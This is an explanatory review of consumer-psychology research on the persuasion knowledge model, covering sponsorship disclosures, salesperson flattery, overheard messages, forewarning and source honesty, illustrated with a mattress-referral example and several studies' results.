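# Persuasion knowledge and why trusted sources fail to trigger resistance

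## What the persuasion knowledge model says

The persuasion knowledge model is a theory of how people deal with attempts to influence them. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright introduced it to consumer research in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), arguing that theories of persuasion had ignored what ordinary people know about persuaders' goals and tactics, and about how to handle them. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how the features of a message change people's opinion of a product. Friestad and Wright also considered the recipient, who has met sales pitches before, has views about them and wants something from the exchange too. They wrote about advertisers and salespeople, but most of what they proposed applies wherever one person tries to change another's mind.

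This example illustrates nearly all of the persuasion knowledge model. Ana needs a mattress and asks her friend Ben for advice. Ben recommends the one he owns, says he has slept better since he bought it, and sends her a link for 10% off. Ana buys it. A month later she hears that Ben earns a commission on every sale through his link.

Ana is the *target*, the person the attempt is aimed at. Ben is the *agent*, meaning whoever the target holds responsible for the attempt. If Ana decides the mattress company put Ben up to it, the company becomes an agent as well. Her *persuasion knowledge* is what she believes about other people's persuasive motives and tactics, and about how to respond to them. She already knew that companies pay people to recommend things, but she had never thought of applying this to Ben.

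When Ana learns about the commission, she notices that the message was an attempt to influence, which is *recognition*. *Understanding of persuasive intent* means grasping that the attempt aimed to change her own choice. She could recognise the link as marketing and still assume that Ben was just passing it along. Her conclusion about why he sent it (money, kindness or both) is a *motive inference*. *Coping* is whatever she then does in pursuit of her own goals, including keeping the mattress and being glad of the discount. *Resistance* is coping that works against the message, such as arguing with it in her head, giving less weight to Ben's praise or avoiding his links in future. *Scrutiny* is how carefully she thinks about the content, for instance whether she asks if the mattress was the reason Ben slept better.

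Ben could have warned Ana with a *sponsorship disclosure*, such as "I get paid if you buy through this," or an *intent disclosure*, such as "I'm hoping to talk you out of the cheaper one," which reveals what he wants her to do. If she had typed her question into a shop's chat window instead, a notice that an AI was answering would have been an *identity disclosure*. Each disclosure gives her a different fact, and she may not infer the others from it.

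### What a target knows

In Friestad and Wright's model, the target of a persuasion attempt draws on three kinds of knowledge, which the data scientist Chen Xing describes in *Notes on Friestad & Wright (1994)*. Topic knowledge is about the subject under discussion, such as what Ana knows about mattresses. Agent knowledge is about the persuader's traits, competence and goals, such as what Ana knows about Ben. Persuasion knowledge is about persuasion itself.

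Persuasion knowledge includes beliefs about which tactics exist, such as the offer that ends at midnight, and about what they do to the mind, for example that a deadline makes shoppers stop comparing prices. It also includes judgements about how well a tactic works and whether it is fair. People can think a tactic is effective without thinking it is fair. Ana might think a friend's testimony and an undeclared commission are equally powerful, but consider only the testimony fair. These beliefs and judgements may be wrong. Somebody can be on guard against celebrity endorsements, which may hardly affect them, and have no defence against praise from a colleague.

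People can use one store of knowledge to make up for gaps in another. According to Xing's summary, people who know little about a topic, as most of us do about mattresses, rely more on persuasion knowledge. People also try harder to assess an agent who is unfamiliar, who tries something new, or on whom they will depend later. Ben is an old friend doing what friends do, so Ana has little reason to assess him. The model therefore gives us reason to expect a problem with trusted sources, because the conditions that prompt people to examine an agent are largely missing.

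People build up persuasion knowledge over time from their own dealings with sellers, from watching others and from talk about advertising in their culture. They also practise persuasion themselves, and the course notes *Persuasion and attitude change* point out that people switch easily between target and agent and take their knowledge with them. Children and adolescents have less of it than adults, and adults keep learning because marketers keep inventing tactics. According to Xing's summary, some research findings therefore hold only for their time. A tactic that worked on shoppers in 1990 may fail on shoppers who have since learned to spot it.

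What people learn about persuasion in one medium may also not carry over to another. A person with thirty years' experience of television commercials has very little experience of talking software. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, which applies the model to choices such as where to eat, argues that even a slight change in how a persuasive attempt reaches people can have surprisingly large effects. People may draw on different persuasion knowledge when they choose a restaurant on the review site Yelp than when they choose one in a conversation with a device.

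### When an act becomes a tactic

Ana sees the discount link as a favour until she hears about the commission, and then she sees it as a sales tool. She remembers Ben's praise differently and revises her opinion of both him and the mattress. Friestad and Wright call this the change-of-meaning principle. Once a target comes to see an agent's action as a tactic, the action takes on a new meaning, and the target responds to that meaning. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* gives a case in which the action is an omission. A diner who sees no hygiene grade on a restaurant's Yelp page may assume it is an oversight or a glitch, but one who knows why a business might leave out a grade may find the omission sinister, even without prompting.

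Conversely, an action that nobody recognizes as a tactic should meet no coping, and may work better for that reason. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, tested this with a seemingly innocent survey question. Asking people whether they intend to do something can make them more likely to do it. In a 1980 experiment that Williams and colleagues recount, 4% of a comparison group agreed to volunteer three hours for the American Cancer Society, against 31% of people who had earlier predicted whether they would.

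Williams and colleagues asked marketing students how likely they were to floss, or to eat fatty foods, in the coming week. Some students saw only the question, while others also saw a small tag below it naming a sponsor. The sponsor was either a professional body (the American Dental Association or the American Medical Association) or an invented trade group with something to gain (makers of dental products, or fruit growers). Of the 232 students, 205 came back a week later and reported what they had done. A separate group of 69 people rated how far the questions seemed designed to persuade, on a scale from 1 to 7.

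| What people saw | Perceived persuasive intent (1–7) | Times flossed in the week | Times ate fatty food in the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question about that behaviour | – | 6.41 | 4.33 |
| Question alone | 2.43 | 10.00 | 1.95 |
| Question from a professional body | 3.20 | 8.30 | 2.85 |
| Question from a trade group | 5.89 | 1.75 | 3.74 |

When no source was named, the question changed behaviour considerably and aroused almost no suspicion. Questions from professional bodies aroused slightly more suspicion but still changed behaviour. People thought the trade groups were plainly trying to persuade them. The trade groups' question about fatty food had no reliable effect, and their question about flossing backfired.

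These results support the principle well, but they have some weaknesses. For fatty food, the difference between the professional body and the trade group was not statistically significant, so only the flossing results distinguish a trusted sponsor from a self-interested one. The students also reported their own behaviour, and a fall from more than six flossings a week to fewer than two is larger than most people would expect from a one-line tag. In further experiments, Williams and colleagues found that people corrected for the question's influence only when they had enough attention to spare, so recognising a persuasion attempt is not always enough for people to resist it.

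### Coping is wider than resistance

In Friestad and Wright's model, targets use persuasion knowledge to try to keep control over the outcome and reach their own goals, which might be a sound opinion of the product, a sound opinion of the agent, or a better grasp of how persuasion works. Using it doesn't, by definition, make them harder to persuade, and they may even admire a skilful pitch. Ana can see exactly what Ben is doing and still buy the mattress, because it is a good one and she would like the 10%.

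Much of the later research treated persuasion knowledge and scepticism as going together. Isaac and Grayson's *Beyond Skepticism* (2017) challenged this with four studies in which drawing on persuasion knowledge could make an offer more credible. In one part of the research, as Zach Schonbrun reported in *The New York Times*, 400 people judged 20 common advertising tactics, and 13 drew favourable responses. People liked promises to match a competitor's price, high ratings on Amazon or Yelp, and rankings by an outside publication. They thought it deceptive or manipulative to use paid actors in place of real people, or to hire celebrities to profess their love of a product. The participants knew they were judging advertising tactics, so a failure to notice the tactics cannot explain the favourable responses. Isaac added that such judgements shift over time, and that tactics once thought disreputable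 can become widely accepted.

*Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), a meta-analysis, reports that persuasion knowledge mostly increases coping and lowers people's opinion of what marketers do, though results vary considerably between studies. This average tendency towards resistance may partly reflect which tactics were studied, since researchers interested in defence have good reason to choose sly ones.

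Persuasion can fail without resistance. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes motivated resistance, in which people want to avoid being influenced and act on that wish, from a simple lack of attitude change. If Ana had ignored Ben's link because she had no money that month, she would not have been resisting him.

### Four steps, and three ways past them

In an episode like Ana's, the target notices the attempt, infers a motive, judges whether the motive and the tactic are acceptable, and responds. People may skip steps or return to earlier ones, as Ana did when she reinterpreted a month-old conversation in light of a commission. But the steps help us identify where a defence failed, or whether there was anything to defend against. A trusted source can get past resistance at several of these steps.

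Sometimes the target does not notice an attempt to influence them because nothing in the situation marks the message as one, so the later steps never begin. The clearest examples are the students who answered a bare question about flossing and Ana on the day she bought the mattress.

Sometimes the target notices a persuasion attempt and accepts it. Suppose Ben had mentioned the commission at the start, and Ana had thought, "Fair enough, he does sleep on the thing, and I get a discount." All four steps would have taken place, with the last in Ben's favour. The price-matching shops in Isaac and Grayson's research benefit from this kind of judgement. Ana would have used her persuasion knowledge, so it would not have failed, even if she was mistaken about Ben.

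Low scrutiny is harder to define. The target believes the source without thinking much about the content, regardless of what she has noticed. Ana might know about the commission, and know that commissions generally bias people's advice, yet never examine what Ben said because he is usually right. Psychologists have long suspected that credible sources work partly like this. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt discuss the idea that a highly credible source inhibits counterarguing, the silent production of objections. They cite a 1969 experiment in which people produced fewer counterarguments to a competent source than to an incompetent one. They also warn that the wider evidence is mixed, and that credible sources do not always persuade better.

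In all these cases the person moves towards the message's position, as she might if the message contained good reasons and she weighed them properly. An observer can tell the cases apart only with further evidence, such as whether the target noticed a persuasion attempt, whether she thought it fair, and how much thought she gave to what the agent told her. The difference matters in practice because a label reading "advertisement" might help somebody who had not noticed the attempt, but it offers little to somebody who noticed and approved, and it may not make a trusting reader any more careful.

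### Asking people what they noticed

Researchers measure two things they call persuasion knowledge. The first is the lasting knowledge a person has about persuasion. Questionnaires measure this by asking about advertising in general, such as who pays for a brand to appear in a television programme, what the brand hopes to gain, and whether the practice is honest. The second is activation, meaning whether any of that knowledge came to mind during a particular message. Ana knew plenty about persuasion on the day she bought the mattress, but none of it came to mind. A high score on a general questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what a person will notice when a friend, or an assistant on their phone, recommends something.

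*Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares prevention-focused people, who concentrate on avoiding losses, with promotion-focused people, who concentrate on gains. The two groups judged brands similarly when cues made manipulative intent very obvious and when nothing suggested it. Lasting differences in vigilance affected their judgments only when intent was ambiguous.

Researchers also need separate questions to measure recognition and understanding of intent. To measure recognition, they may show people a video or a blog post and ask whether it contained advertising. To measure understanding, they ask people to rate statements about the message's purpose. Williams and colleagues used two statements: that the question's purpose was to change the reader's behaviour, and that its author was obviously trying to persuade. Someone can say that a message contained advertising but disagree with both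 statements, so a study that measures only recognition cannot show that people understood the message's purpose.

Many studies also measure critical attitudes. *How Age and Disclosures of Sponsored Influencer Videos Affect Adolescents' Knowledge* distinguishes conceptual persuasion knowledge, which covers recognition and understanding, from attitudinal persuasion knowledge, which covers critical attitudes such as scepticism and dislike. Conceptual knowledge can lead to the attitudinal kind. The paper describes a study of children aged eight and nine in which only those who saw a brand's online game as a type of advertising were more sceptical of it. The distinction is useful, but counting dislike as a form of persuasion knowledge makes a finding that persuasion knowledge goes with resistance partly true by definition. It also overlooks people who noticed the persuasion and approved of it.

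The timing of the question is also a problem for all of these measures. Asking "was this trying to persuade you?" suggests that it might have been. If researchers ask before people give their opinion of the product, the question may create the suspicion it is supposed to detect. If they ask afterwards, people may infer an intent they hadn't considered until then. Williams and colleagues avoided both problems in their flossing study by asking a separate group, but this meant they could not tell whether the students who recognized the trade group's intent were the ones who stopped flossing.

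Experiments suggest that some of the scepticism reported in persuasion research may have come from the researchers' own prompts. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* found that a prompt that aroused suspicion made promotion-focused people react much as more vigilant people did. *Priming Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2020) examined the prompts researchers use to bring persuasion knowledge to mind, many of which mention only the bad motives a persuader might have. Three experiments with more than 2,500 people compared these one-sided prompts with balanced ones, which also mention good motives, and found that the choice of prompt could alter how sceptical people became. The same doubt applies to any study that tells people a source may be manipulating them and then reports that they grew wary.

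### What the model still lacks

Isaac and Calder's main criticism in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (2025) is that, after three decades, research on the model has produced many findings but has explained less well why they occur. They credit the field with documenting effects that apply to advertising in traditional media, and ask for theory to explain them. They suggest looking to dual-processing theories, which distinguish effortful thinking about a message from quicker, less effortful reactions to it. These theories disagree about how the two relate. As *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* explains, the elaboration likelihood model treats them as alternative routes, with a person's motivation and ability determining which one they take. The heuristic-systematic model allows both kinds of processing at once.

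The 1994 model allows for two ways a reader might come to think less of a product after spotting an advertisement, and it does not settle when she will use which. She may argue with the ad's claims point by point, or she may apply a rule of thumb, such as "it's an ad, so believe it less", without reading on. The difference matters for predicting what a warning will do. Being tired or busy should stop her from arguing carefully but not from applying the rule, though the rule would also make her discount a good argument as heavily as a bad one.

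Isaac and Calder also want research to include content marketing, in which a brand's message comes as something people would choose to read or watch anyway. In an earlier working paper, *Persuasion Knowledge in an Evolving Media Landscape* (2023), they argued that the model must cover both what people know about how marketers use media and the cues in a situation that bring this knowledge to mind. Viewers can recognise a television commercial because it interrupts the programme, but a brand's helpful article lacks that cue.

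Conversational software is even harder to fit into the model. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) proposes a related scheme for chatbots, virtual characters and social robots. It describes how an artificial agent's knowledge of itself, its user and the situation shapes its persuasive behaviour, and how users respond. Experiments have yet to establish how the parts of the scheme relate. The scheme also treats the machine as the agent, but users may not. In Friestad and Wright's model, the target has somebody in mind whose goals she can consider. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a tool, like a calculator or a search box, may not look for a motive in it or think of the company behind it.

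## Salespeople who flatter: when people infer a motive

Salespeople are about the easiest persuaders to suspect, since everyone knows that shops want to sell things, but shoppers don't always use this knowledge. When a clerk says that a jacket suits her, a customer may conclude that the clerk wants a sale, or she may simply be pleased. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, studied what determines whether customers infer a motive. Flattery is a good way to study this because a compliment sounds much the same whether or not the clerk means it, so the customer has to work out the motive from something else.

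### Busy shoppers and idle observers

In the basic scenario, a clerk compliments a customer either before a purchase, when the compliment could plainly help close the sale, or afterward, when the clerk has little left to gain. The timing changes the *accessibility* of a sales motive, meaning how readily that motive comes to mind.

Campbell and Kirmani also compared customers with people who only observed the exchange. A customer has to follow the conversation, think of replies and judge the product, while an observer is free to think about the clerk's motives. The comparison therefore varies *cognitive capacity*, the attention a person can spare for working out why someone is behaving a certain way. According to Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the experiments measured participants' suspicious thoughts, their inferences about the clerk's intent and how sincere they found the clerk.

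When the compliment came before the purchase, customers and observers were both suspicious and rated the clerk as less sincere. When it came afterwards, customers were less likely than observers to infer a sales motive and rated the clerk as more sincere. Differences in suspicion statistically accounted for the differences in sincerity ratings.

Campbell and Kirmani explain this with a two-stage theory of how people judge one another. People first form an impression automatically, so a clerk who says something nice seems nice. They may then correct that impression by considering what else could explain the remark. The correction takes effort, though even a busy customer can manage it if the motive is obvious. Otherwise, the customer has to look for a motive, perhaps by asking whether a clerk who has already made the sale might want her to come back next month. A customer who is counting her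 change has little attention for that, and nothing prompts her to start, so she keeps her first impression.

Spare attention made people more suspicious, but their suspicions were not necessarily correct, since a clerk who praises sunglasses she has already sold may just like them.

Comparing customers with observers is also a problem because they differ in more than attention. The customer has an interest in believing the compliment, while the observer may have an interest in disbelieving it. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, propose that people who watch somebody else receive a compliment spontaneously compare themselves with that person, even when they consciously think the compliment is sincere. Observers may therefore seem to think more clearly than customers partly because they are envious.

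Further experiments in the 2000 paper partly answer this. Xing reports that busy customers became more suspicious when the researchers reminded them of persuasion motives beforehand, in a context unrelated to selling. Bringing unrelated ideas to mind could stop even observers from suspecting the clerk. Vanity and envy should have been much the same with or without these reminders, so they can't be the whole explanation. Reminders about persuaders' motives raised suspicion, but reminders about their tactics in general did not, so a customer who knows that salespeople flatter may still not become suspicious without thinking about what this one wants.

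### Distrust after the sale

In a study published in 2007, Kelley Main, Darren Dahl and Peter Darke tested the effect of compliments on 102 students who bought sunglasses at a kiosk in the University of British Columbia's student union building. According to Lorraine Chan's *Christmas Clerks Beware* (2006), the clerks told some shoppers before they paid that the sunglasses looked good on them, told others the same thing after they paid, and only chatted with the rest. The shoppers then filled in a questionnaire about whether and when the clerk had flattered them, and how trustworthy they found the clerk.

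Shoppers distrusted the flattering clerk even when the compliment came too late to affect the sale. The researchers call this a *sinister attribution error*, which means seeing a bad motive with little reason. Main (2005) had found the same pattern in her thesis, *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*. People who read about a sale reacted more negatively to a late compliment than the situation warranted. People in a real shop were even less likely to distinguish late compliments from early ones, and responded to whether the clerk had flattered them at all. In another field experiment, the clerk gave a negative evaluation before the compliment, which should have made the praise more believable, but shoppers responded only slightly better.

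These results seem to conflict with the earlier ones. A shopper at a kiosk is presumably busy, so she should have been fairly lenient about a compliment with no obvious motive. Part of the conflict arises because the studies compared different groups. Campbell and Kirmani compared customers with observers, whereas the kiosk study compared customers who were complimented with customers who were not. A customer can be less suspicious than an observer and still trust a flatterer less than a clerk who talks about the weather. But if people became suspicious only by working out a motive, the timing should have mattered at the kiosk too.

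The most likely explanation is that shoppers have a quicker way to become suspicious. They may have a rule that salespeople's compliments are not to be trusted, and apply it without asking what this clerk could gain. Applying such a rule takes hardly any attention, so busy shoppers could still do it. Many people probably have one. Lorraine Chan cites a 2003 survey in which only 10% of consumers expressed any trust in sales agents, about the same as for national politicians (9%) and far below car mechanics (33%). People can learn such distrust from bad experiences and then apply it widely. *Suspicious minds* (Ray, 2007) describes research by Darke and Robin Ritchie in which deceptive advertisements made people distrust later advertisements, including those from other companies, and the effect lasted at least 24 hours.

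The role of salesperson alone seems able to trigger suspicion, justified or not. The kiosk study can't quite establish this, because everyone who gave a compliment was a salesperson. People might also have distrusted a stranger at a bus stop who admired their sunglasses.

In *Sensitivity to Ulterior Motives in Retail Settings* (Main, Guo and White, 2019), a man at a university offered chocolate samples to 84 passers-by, telling some that he was a consultant for the chocolate company and others that he was a student research assistant. People in a separate test thought the consultant was much more likely to be selling something. Passers-by who had worked in sales stayed longer with the student (3.7 minutes) than with the consultant (2.8 minutes). Those who had never worked in sales stayed about 3.1 minutes with either.

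Main and colleagues then had 161 students read a scene about buying sunglasses, in which the clerk gave compliments either before or after the purchase. They asked some of the students with sales experience to list things they used to do at work, and others to list things they do when shopping. The students rated how willing they would be to deal with the clerk again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Who read the scene | Compliments before purchase | Compliments after purchase |
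|---|---|---|
| No sales experience | 3.57 | 3.53 |
| Sales experience, no reminder | 3.51 | 4.37 |
| Sales experience, reminded of selling | 3.14 | 4.12 |
| Sales experience, reminded of shopping | 3.56 | 3.43 |

People with sales experience were warmer towards the clerk who had nothing left to gain, unless they had just been reminded of being shoppers. The reminders were assigned at random, so personality differences between former clerks and everybody else cannot explain the reminder's effect. The shopper's role seems to bring a habit of suspicion.

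Students in Main and colleagues' study saw late compliments as less of an attempt to influence the purchase than early ones (4.13 against 5.59 out of 7), and this difference did not vary reliably between those with and without sales experience. The students who had never sold anything may therefore have noticed that the clerk had less to gain and disliked the clerk anyway. If so, they drew a sensible inference about the motive, but it did not affect how they responded to the clerk. This differs slightly from Main and colleagues' own explanation, which is that people without sales experience are less able to detect that a motive is weak.

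A larger online experiment, with 756 people, tested whether a poster at the shop entrance could soften this reaction by inviting customers to see the day from an employee's point of view. After reading it, people without sales experience were more willing to deal again with a clerk who complimented them late than with one who did so early (4.92 against 4.29). Without the poster, the timing made almost no difference. This evidence is weak, because the difference in the poster's effect between people with and without sales experience was not statistically significant, and the poster had no comparable effect on intentions to buy.

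### When discounting wears off

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta's 2010 research suggests that flattery may help sell things even when people suspect a motive. They showed people a leaflet from a department store that praised the reader's sense of fashion, which the store could not have known. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that participants overwhelmingly recognised the leaflet as flattery intended to sell them clothes.

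The researchers gave some participants five seconds to answer each question about the leaflet and the store, and let others take as long as they liked. According to their university, HKUST in Hong Kong, people who had to answer quickly were far more positive about the leaflet and the store's sincerity. Chan and Sengupta distinguish an *explicit attitude*, the opinion people reach after discounting the flattery, from an *implicit attitude*, an automatic reaction to the pleasure of a compliment. They argue that discounting leaves the implicit attitude in place.

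In another experiment, participants chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store whose leaflet contained no flattery. Of those who chose straight away, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Scepticism among those who chose straight away therefore only brought the flattering store roughly level with its rival.

When participants read that the store had high prices or a limited range of clothes, their considered opinion of it fell, but their quick reactions stayed as favourable as before. According to Scientific American, the quick reactions also predicted better than the considered opinions whether people intended to shop there. Participants who first wrote about something they valued in themselves were less susceptible to the flattery, while those who wrote about something they wanted to change were more susceptible.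 This fits the idea that flattery works because people want to think well of themselves.

The results can be explained without assuming that people hold two separate attitudes. An answer given in five seconds may only be a less considered version of the same opinion, and after three days people may remember that the store was pleasant but forget why they had discounted its praise. Under either explanation, participants noticed the persuasion attempt, inferred the motive and discounted the praise, but their skepticism faded before their pleasure did. Recognizing a persuasion attempt therefore doesn't fully protect people, even those who respond by resisting. However, the experiments involved a leaflet and a coupon, and people choosing a pension might return to their doubts more often.

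A low opinion of the agent may not prevent a sale. *Sales and sincerity* (2008) looked at recommendations from customers whom a company rewards for bringing in others, which is the arrangement Ben had with the mattress company. The researchers prompted some people to think of favours between equals and others to think of a market exchange. Those thinking of favours found the recommender less sincere but were more willing to take up the offer. So a fall in sincerity ratings, which Campbell and Kirmani measured, can't by itself show that people have resisted.

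### When noticing the tactic helps the seller

Flattery before a purchase is also the kind of tactic that people resent. If recognizing a tactic were enough to produce resistance, thinking about any tactic should make people like an advertisement less. An experiment in *Beyond Skepticism* tested this with an advertisement for headphones. Before they saw it, one group considered why a company might have chosen its advertising approach. A comparison group thought about what they look for in headphones.

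Some versions of the advertisement quoted positive reviews from industry experts, a tactic that people in an earlier survey had found credible. Kellogg Insight's *How to Make Ads That Even Savvy Customers Trust* (2017) reports that participants who had thought about the company's approach judged these versions more favourably than the comparison group did. Thinking about the approach did not make judgements more favourable when the advertisement used testimonials from paid actors, a tactic people had found manipulative.

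This is good evidence that recognition and resistance are different things, although the researchers probably influenced the result by encouraging people to keep an open mind about motives. An expert's review also gives buyers useful information about headphones, unlike a compliment on their dress sense. Kent Grayson, one of the researchers, suggests that people may trust tactics such as price matching because they can easily check them. Some apparent approval of a tactic may therefore be respect for evidence.

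### A source in a helper's role

None of the experiments tested a source that appears to be helping, so applying these findings to one is an inference. Suppose somebody asks an assistant, human or software, to help her word a difficult letter, and it steers her towards a particular company's services. There is no till or price tag to remind her of a sales motive, and her attention is on the letter, so both of Campbell and Kirmani's conditions would make suspicion less likely than in a shop. Her rule about salespeople's compliments may not come to mind either, because she does not think of herself as a shopper.

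If she wondered about the motive, she might well conclude that the assistant's job is to be useful, and so think better of its advice. Even if she discounted the advice at the time, her favourable impression of the company might last longer than her doubts.

The chocolate stall results are a reason to be careful with this prediction. Passers-by without sales experience treated the student research assistant, who had no sales motive, just as they treated the company's consultant. He stood behind a table of samples, which may have been enough to make him look like a salesman. A software assistant on a retailer's website may also look like a salesman, and users might then be more guarded with it than with the same software in a word processor.

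## Speakers with no apparent stake: overheard remarks, honest spokespeople and machines

In 1962 the psychologists Elaine Walster and Leon Festinger tested whether people believe a message more readily when it doesn't seem to be meant for them. Their participants overheard two students chatting in the next room who seemed unaware that anyone else was listening. The students also had nothing to sell, whereas a shop clerk's job is enough to make some customers suspicious.

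### Overheard remarks

Walster and Festinger took Stanford University students on a tour of the psychology laboratory. At an observation room, they invited the students to try "blind listening", supposedly a common technique for studying groups, and mentioned that graduate students often used the room as a lounge. Half of the visitors believed the graduate students knew about the listeners, and the other half believed they did not.

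All the visitors heard the same six-minute tape, in which the speakers called the link between smoking and lung cancer a misconception. The speakers described invented studies in which the link disappeared once researchers allowed for other causes, and suggested that smoking might do some good by relieving tension. A week later, a different experimenter came to a regular class with a medical survey, supposedly from the National Institutes of Health, which included four questions about smoking and cancer. The visitors who thought they had been eavesdropping had moved further towards the speakers' opinion than the other visitors.

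The usual explanation, given in a Macmillan psychology textbook, is that the eavesdroppers had no reason to think the speakers were altering what they said. This implies that the eavesdroppers considered the speakers' motives and judged them favourably. But they may not have considered motive at all, because a private conversation doesn't look like an attempt to influence anyone outside it. Both explanations predict the same survey answers.

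In a second experiment, however, Walster and Festinger found that overhearing helped mainly when the subject mattered to the listener personally. Timothy Brock and Lee Becker reported in *Ineffectiveness of "Overheard" Counterpropaganda* (1965) that overhearing gave no advantage to a message that argued against what the listeners wanted. This casts some doubt on the smoking result, since any smoker on the tour would have been pleased to hear that cigarettes were harmless. A speaker's lack of motive may matter most when listeners want to agree.

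Advertisers have long imitated overheard remarks by filming one friend telling another about a product. Viewers know that a company wrote the conversation, so they aren't in the same position as the Stanford visitors. The advertisement may still feel less like a sales pitch than one in which an actor addresses the camera.

### What a warning does

In forewarning experiments, by contrast, researchers tell people in advance that a message is coming, which side it will take, or that somebody intends to change their minds. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo ran some of the best-known of these. In 1979 they presented students with a case for making final-year students sit a comprehensive exam. They warned some of the students beforehand, and varied whether the policy would start soon or years later.

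Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, put the results of this and several dozen other experiments on one scale. They expressed the effect of a warning as a share of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's opinions vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. The effect is positive if the warning moved people towards the message and negative if it moved them away. For Petty and Cacioppo's students, it was −1.32 when the policy was about to start and −0.17 when the policy was years away. Among 75 students, an effect of −0.17 could easily be chance.

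Some of the experiments measured opinions after the warning but before the message, and others measured them after the message. Wood and Quinn analysed the two sets separately and got opposite results.

| Who received the warning | Effect before hearing the message | Effect after hearing the message |
|---|---|---|
| People in the main set of studies | +0.37 (20 studies) | −0.38 (17 studies) |
| People for whom the topic had immediate consequences | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
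| People for whom it did not | +0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People who wrote down their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| People whom the researchers distracted after the warning | +0.60 (2) | +0.20 (3) |

Warning people about a persuasive message seems to help them resist it, at least if they care about the topic. They use the warning to prepare objections, and asking them to write down their thoughts seems to help them do so. In Petty and Cacioppo's 1977 experiments, warned students who wrote down their thoughts ended up further from the message's position than people who had heard neither the warning nor the message. Distraction removed the resistance, which suggests that resistance depends on thought. A delay of a few minutes between the warning and the message strengthened resistance only in people who already had a reason to think about the topic.

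The left-hand column is odder, because merely expecting to hear the other side moved people towards it. Wood and Quinn, drawing on a 1965 paper by William McGuire and Susan Millman, suggest that this happens because people dislike feeling gullible. People who expect to lose an argument can save face by shifting early, so that the change looks like their own idea. Several findings support this. The shift was large when people expected an expert (+0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04). It nearly vanished (+0.08) when researchers announced that the message was cancelled. People who merely learned that an expert held the opposite view, without expecting to hear the case, did not reliably change their minds.

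Early agreement usually disappears once the message arrives, but in a few studies warned people ended up more persuaded than unwarned ones. The largest such effect came from a 1968 experiment by Robert Apsler and David Sears, in which students heard about a university policy that would not take effect for years. Warned students moved much further towards the message than unwarned ones (+1.13), though each group had only 20 people. The other studies of unimportant topics mostly found little effect in either direction, so a warning probably has little effect on people with no stake in the subject.

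Two further results matter for the persuasion knowledge model. First, warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade produced about as much resistance (−0.45) as warnings that mentioned only the topic and the side (−0.42). If resistance came mainly from resenting the attempt, warnings about intent should have had more effect. Knowing what to argue against seems to help people resist as much as knowing that someone wants to persuade them. Second, warnings did not cancel the message's effect. In seven studies, people who heard both a warning and a message were still slightly closer to the message's position than people who had heard neither (+0.21), although the results varied a good deal between studies.

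### Doubting what speakers know and what they say

Listeners usually have to judge a speaker's motives from what they know about the speaker, because most speakers are neither overheard by accident nor announced with a warning. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an influential account of how listeners do this. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. People read about a small western town whose main employer was polluting the river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk its finances, or make gradual changes and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. The researchers varied whether he had worked with industry or with environmental interests, and whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and tourism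 businesses.

A lawyer with an environmental background may believe every word of his speech and still have a one-sided view of the problem. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken call this mismatch between what a speaker believes and reality a *knowledge bias*. A lawyer who tells an environmentalist crowd what it wants to hear may know the facts but withhold some of them. This is a *reporting bias*, a reduced willingness to say what he believes. In the mattress example, Ben's commission gives him a possible reporting bias. If he has only slept on one good mattress, he also has a knowledge bias.

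Readers thought the lawyer sincere but doubted his position when his speech matched his background. They doubted his sincerity as well when it matched his audience's wishes. In both cases they found him less persuasive than a lawyer who went against their expectations. Neither that lawyer's background nor his audience could explain his speech, so the remaining explanation was that the facts had persuaded him.

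This reasoning is sound, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the river needs urgent action. An industry lawyer would call for action 40% of the time if it was needed and 5% of the time if it was not. An environmental group's lawyer would call for it 95% of the time if it was needed and 70% of the time if it was not. Hearing the industry lawyer call for action should raise a listener's estimate from 50% to about 89%, since 40 ÷ (40 + 5) is about 0.89. Hearing the environmental group's lawyer say the same thing should raise it only to about 58%.

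The experiment compared speakers who met expectations with speakers who defied them, so it doesn't show whether self-interest puts a speaker at a disadvantage compared with someone about whom the audience has no expectations. Wood mentions a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano that made this comparison. A speaker who argued as expected was slightly less credible than a speaker with no known leanings, but just as persuasive. Some of the difference in other studies may therefore arise because speakers gain from arguing against their interest, while those who argue for it lose little.

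Wood also expected the bonus to have a limit. A listener who strongly disagrees with a position may refuse to believe that facts led anyone to it, and look for some other bias to explain it. Similar reasoning may explain why Brock and Becker's listeners found views they disliked no more persuasive when they overheard them.

### Why people check honest speakers less

A reputation for honesty also affects how carefully people listen. Priester and Petty (1995), in *Source Attributions and Persuasion*, proposed that people who prefer to save mental effort will not examine a message closely if they can assume the speaker is truthful. In a preliminary study, honesty was the trait people most closely associated with a source of accurate information.

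Researchers measure scrutiny by writing two versions of a message that argue for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. Readers who examine the arguments should find the strong version much more convincing, while readers who simply trust the speaker should respond to both about equally. In Priester and Petty's experiments, people who less enjoy thinking paid more attention to the quality of the arguments when the speaker's honesty was in doubt, while people who enjoy thinking examined the arguments whoever was speaking.

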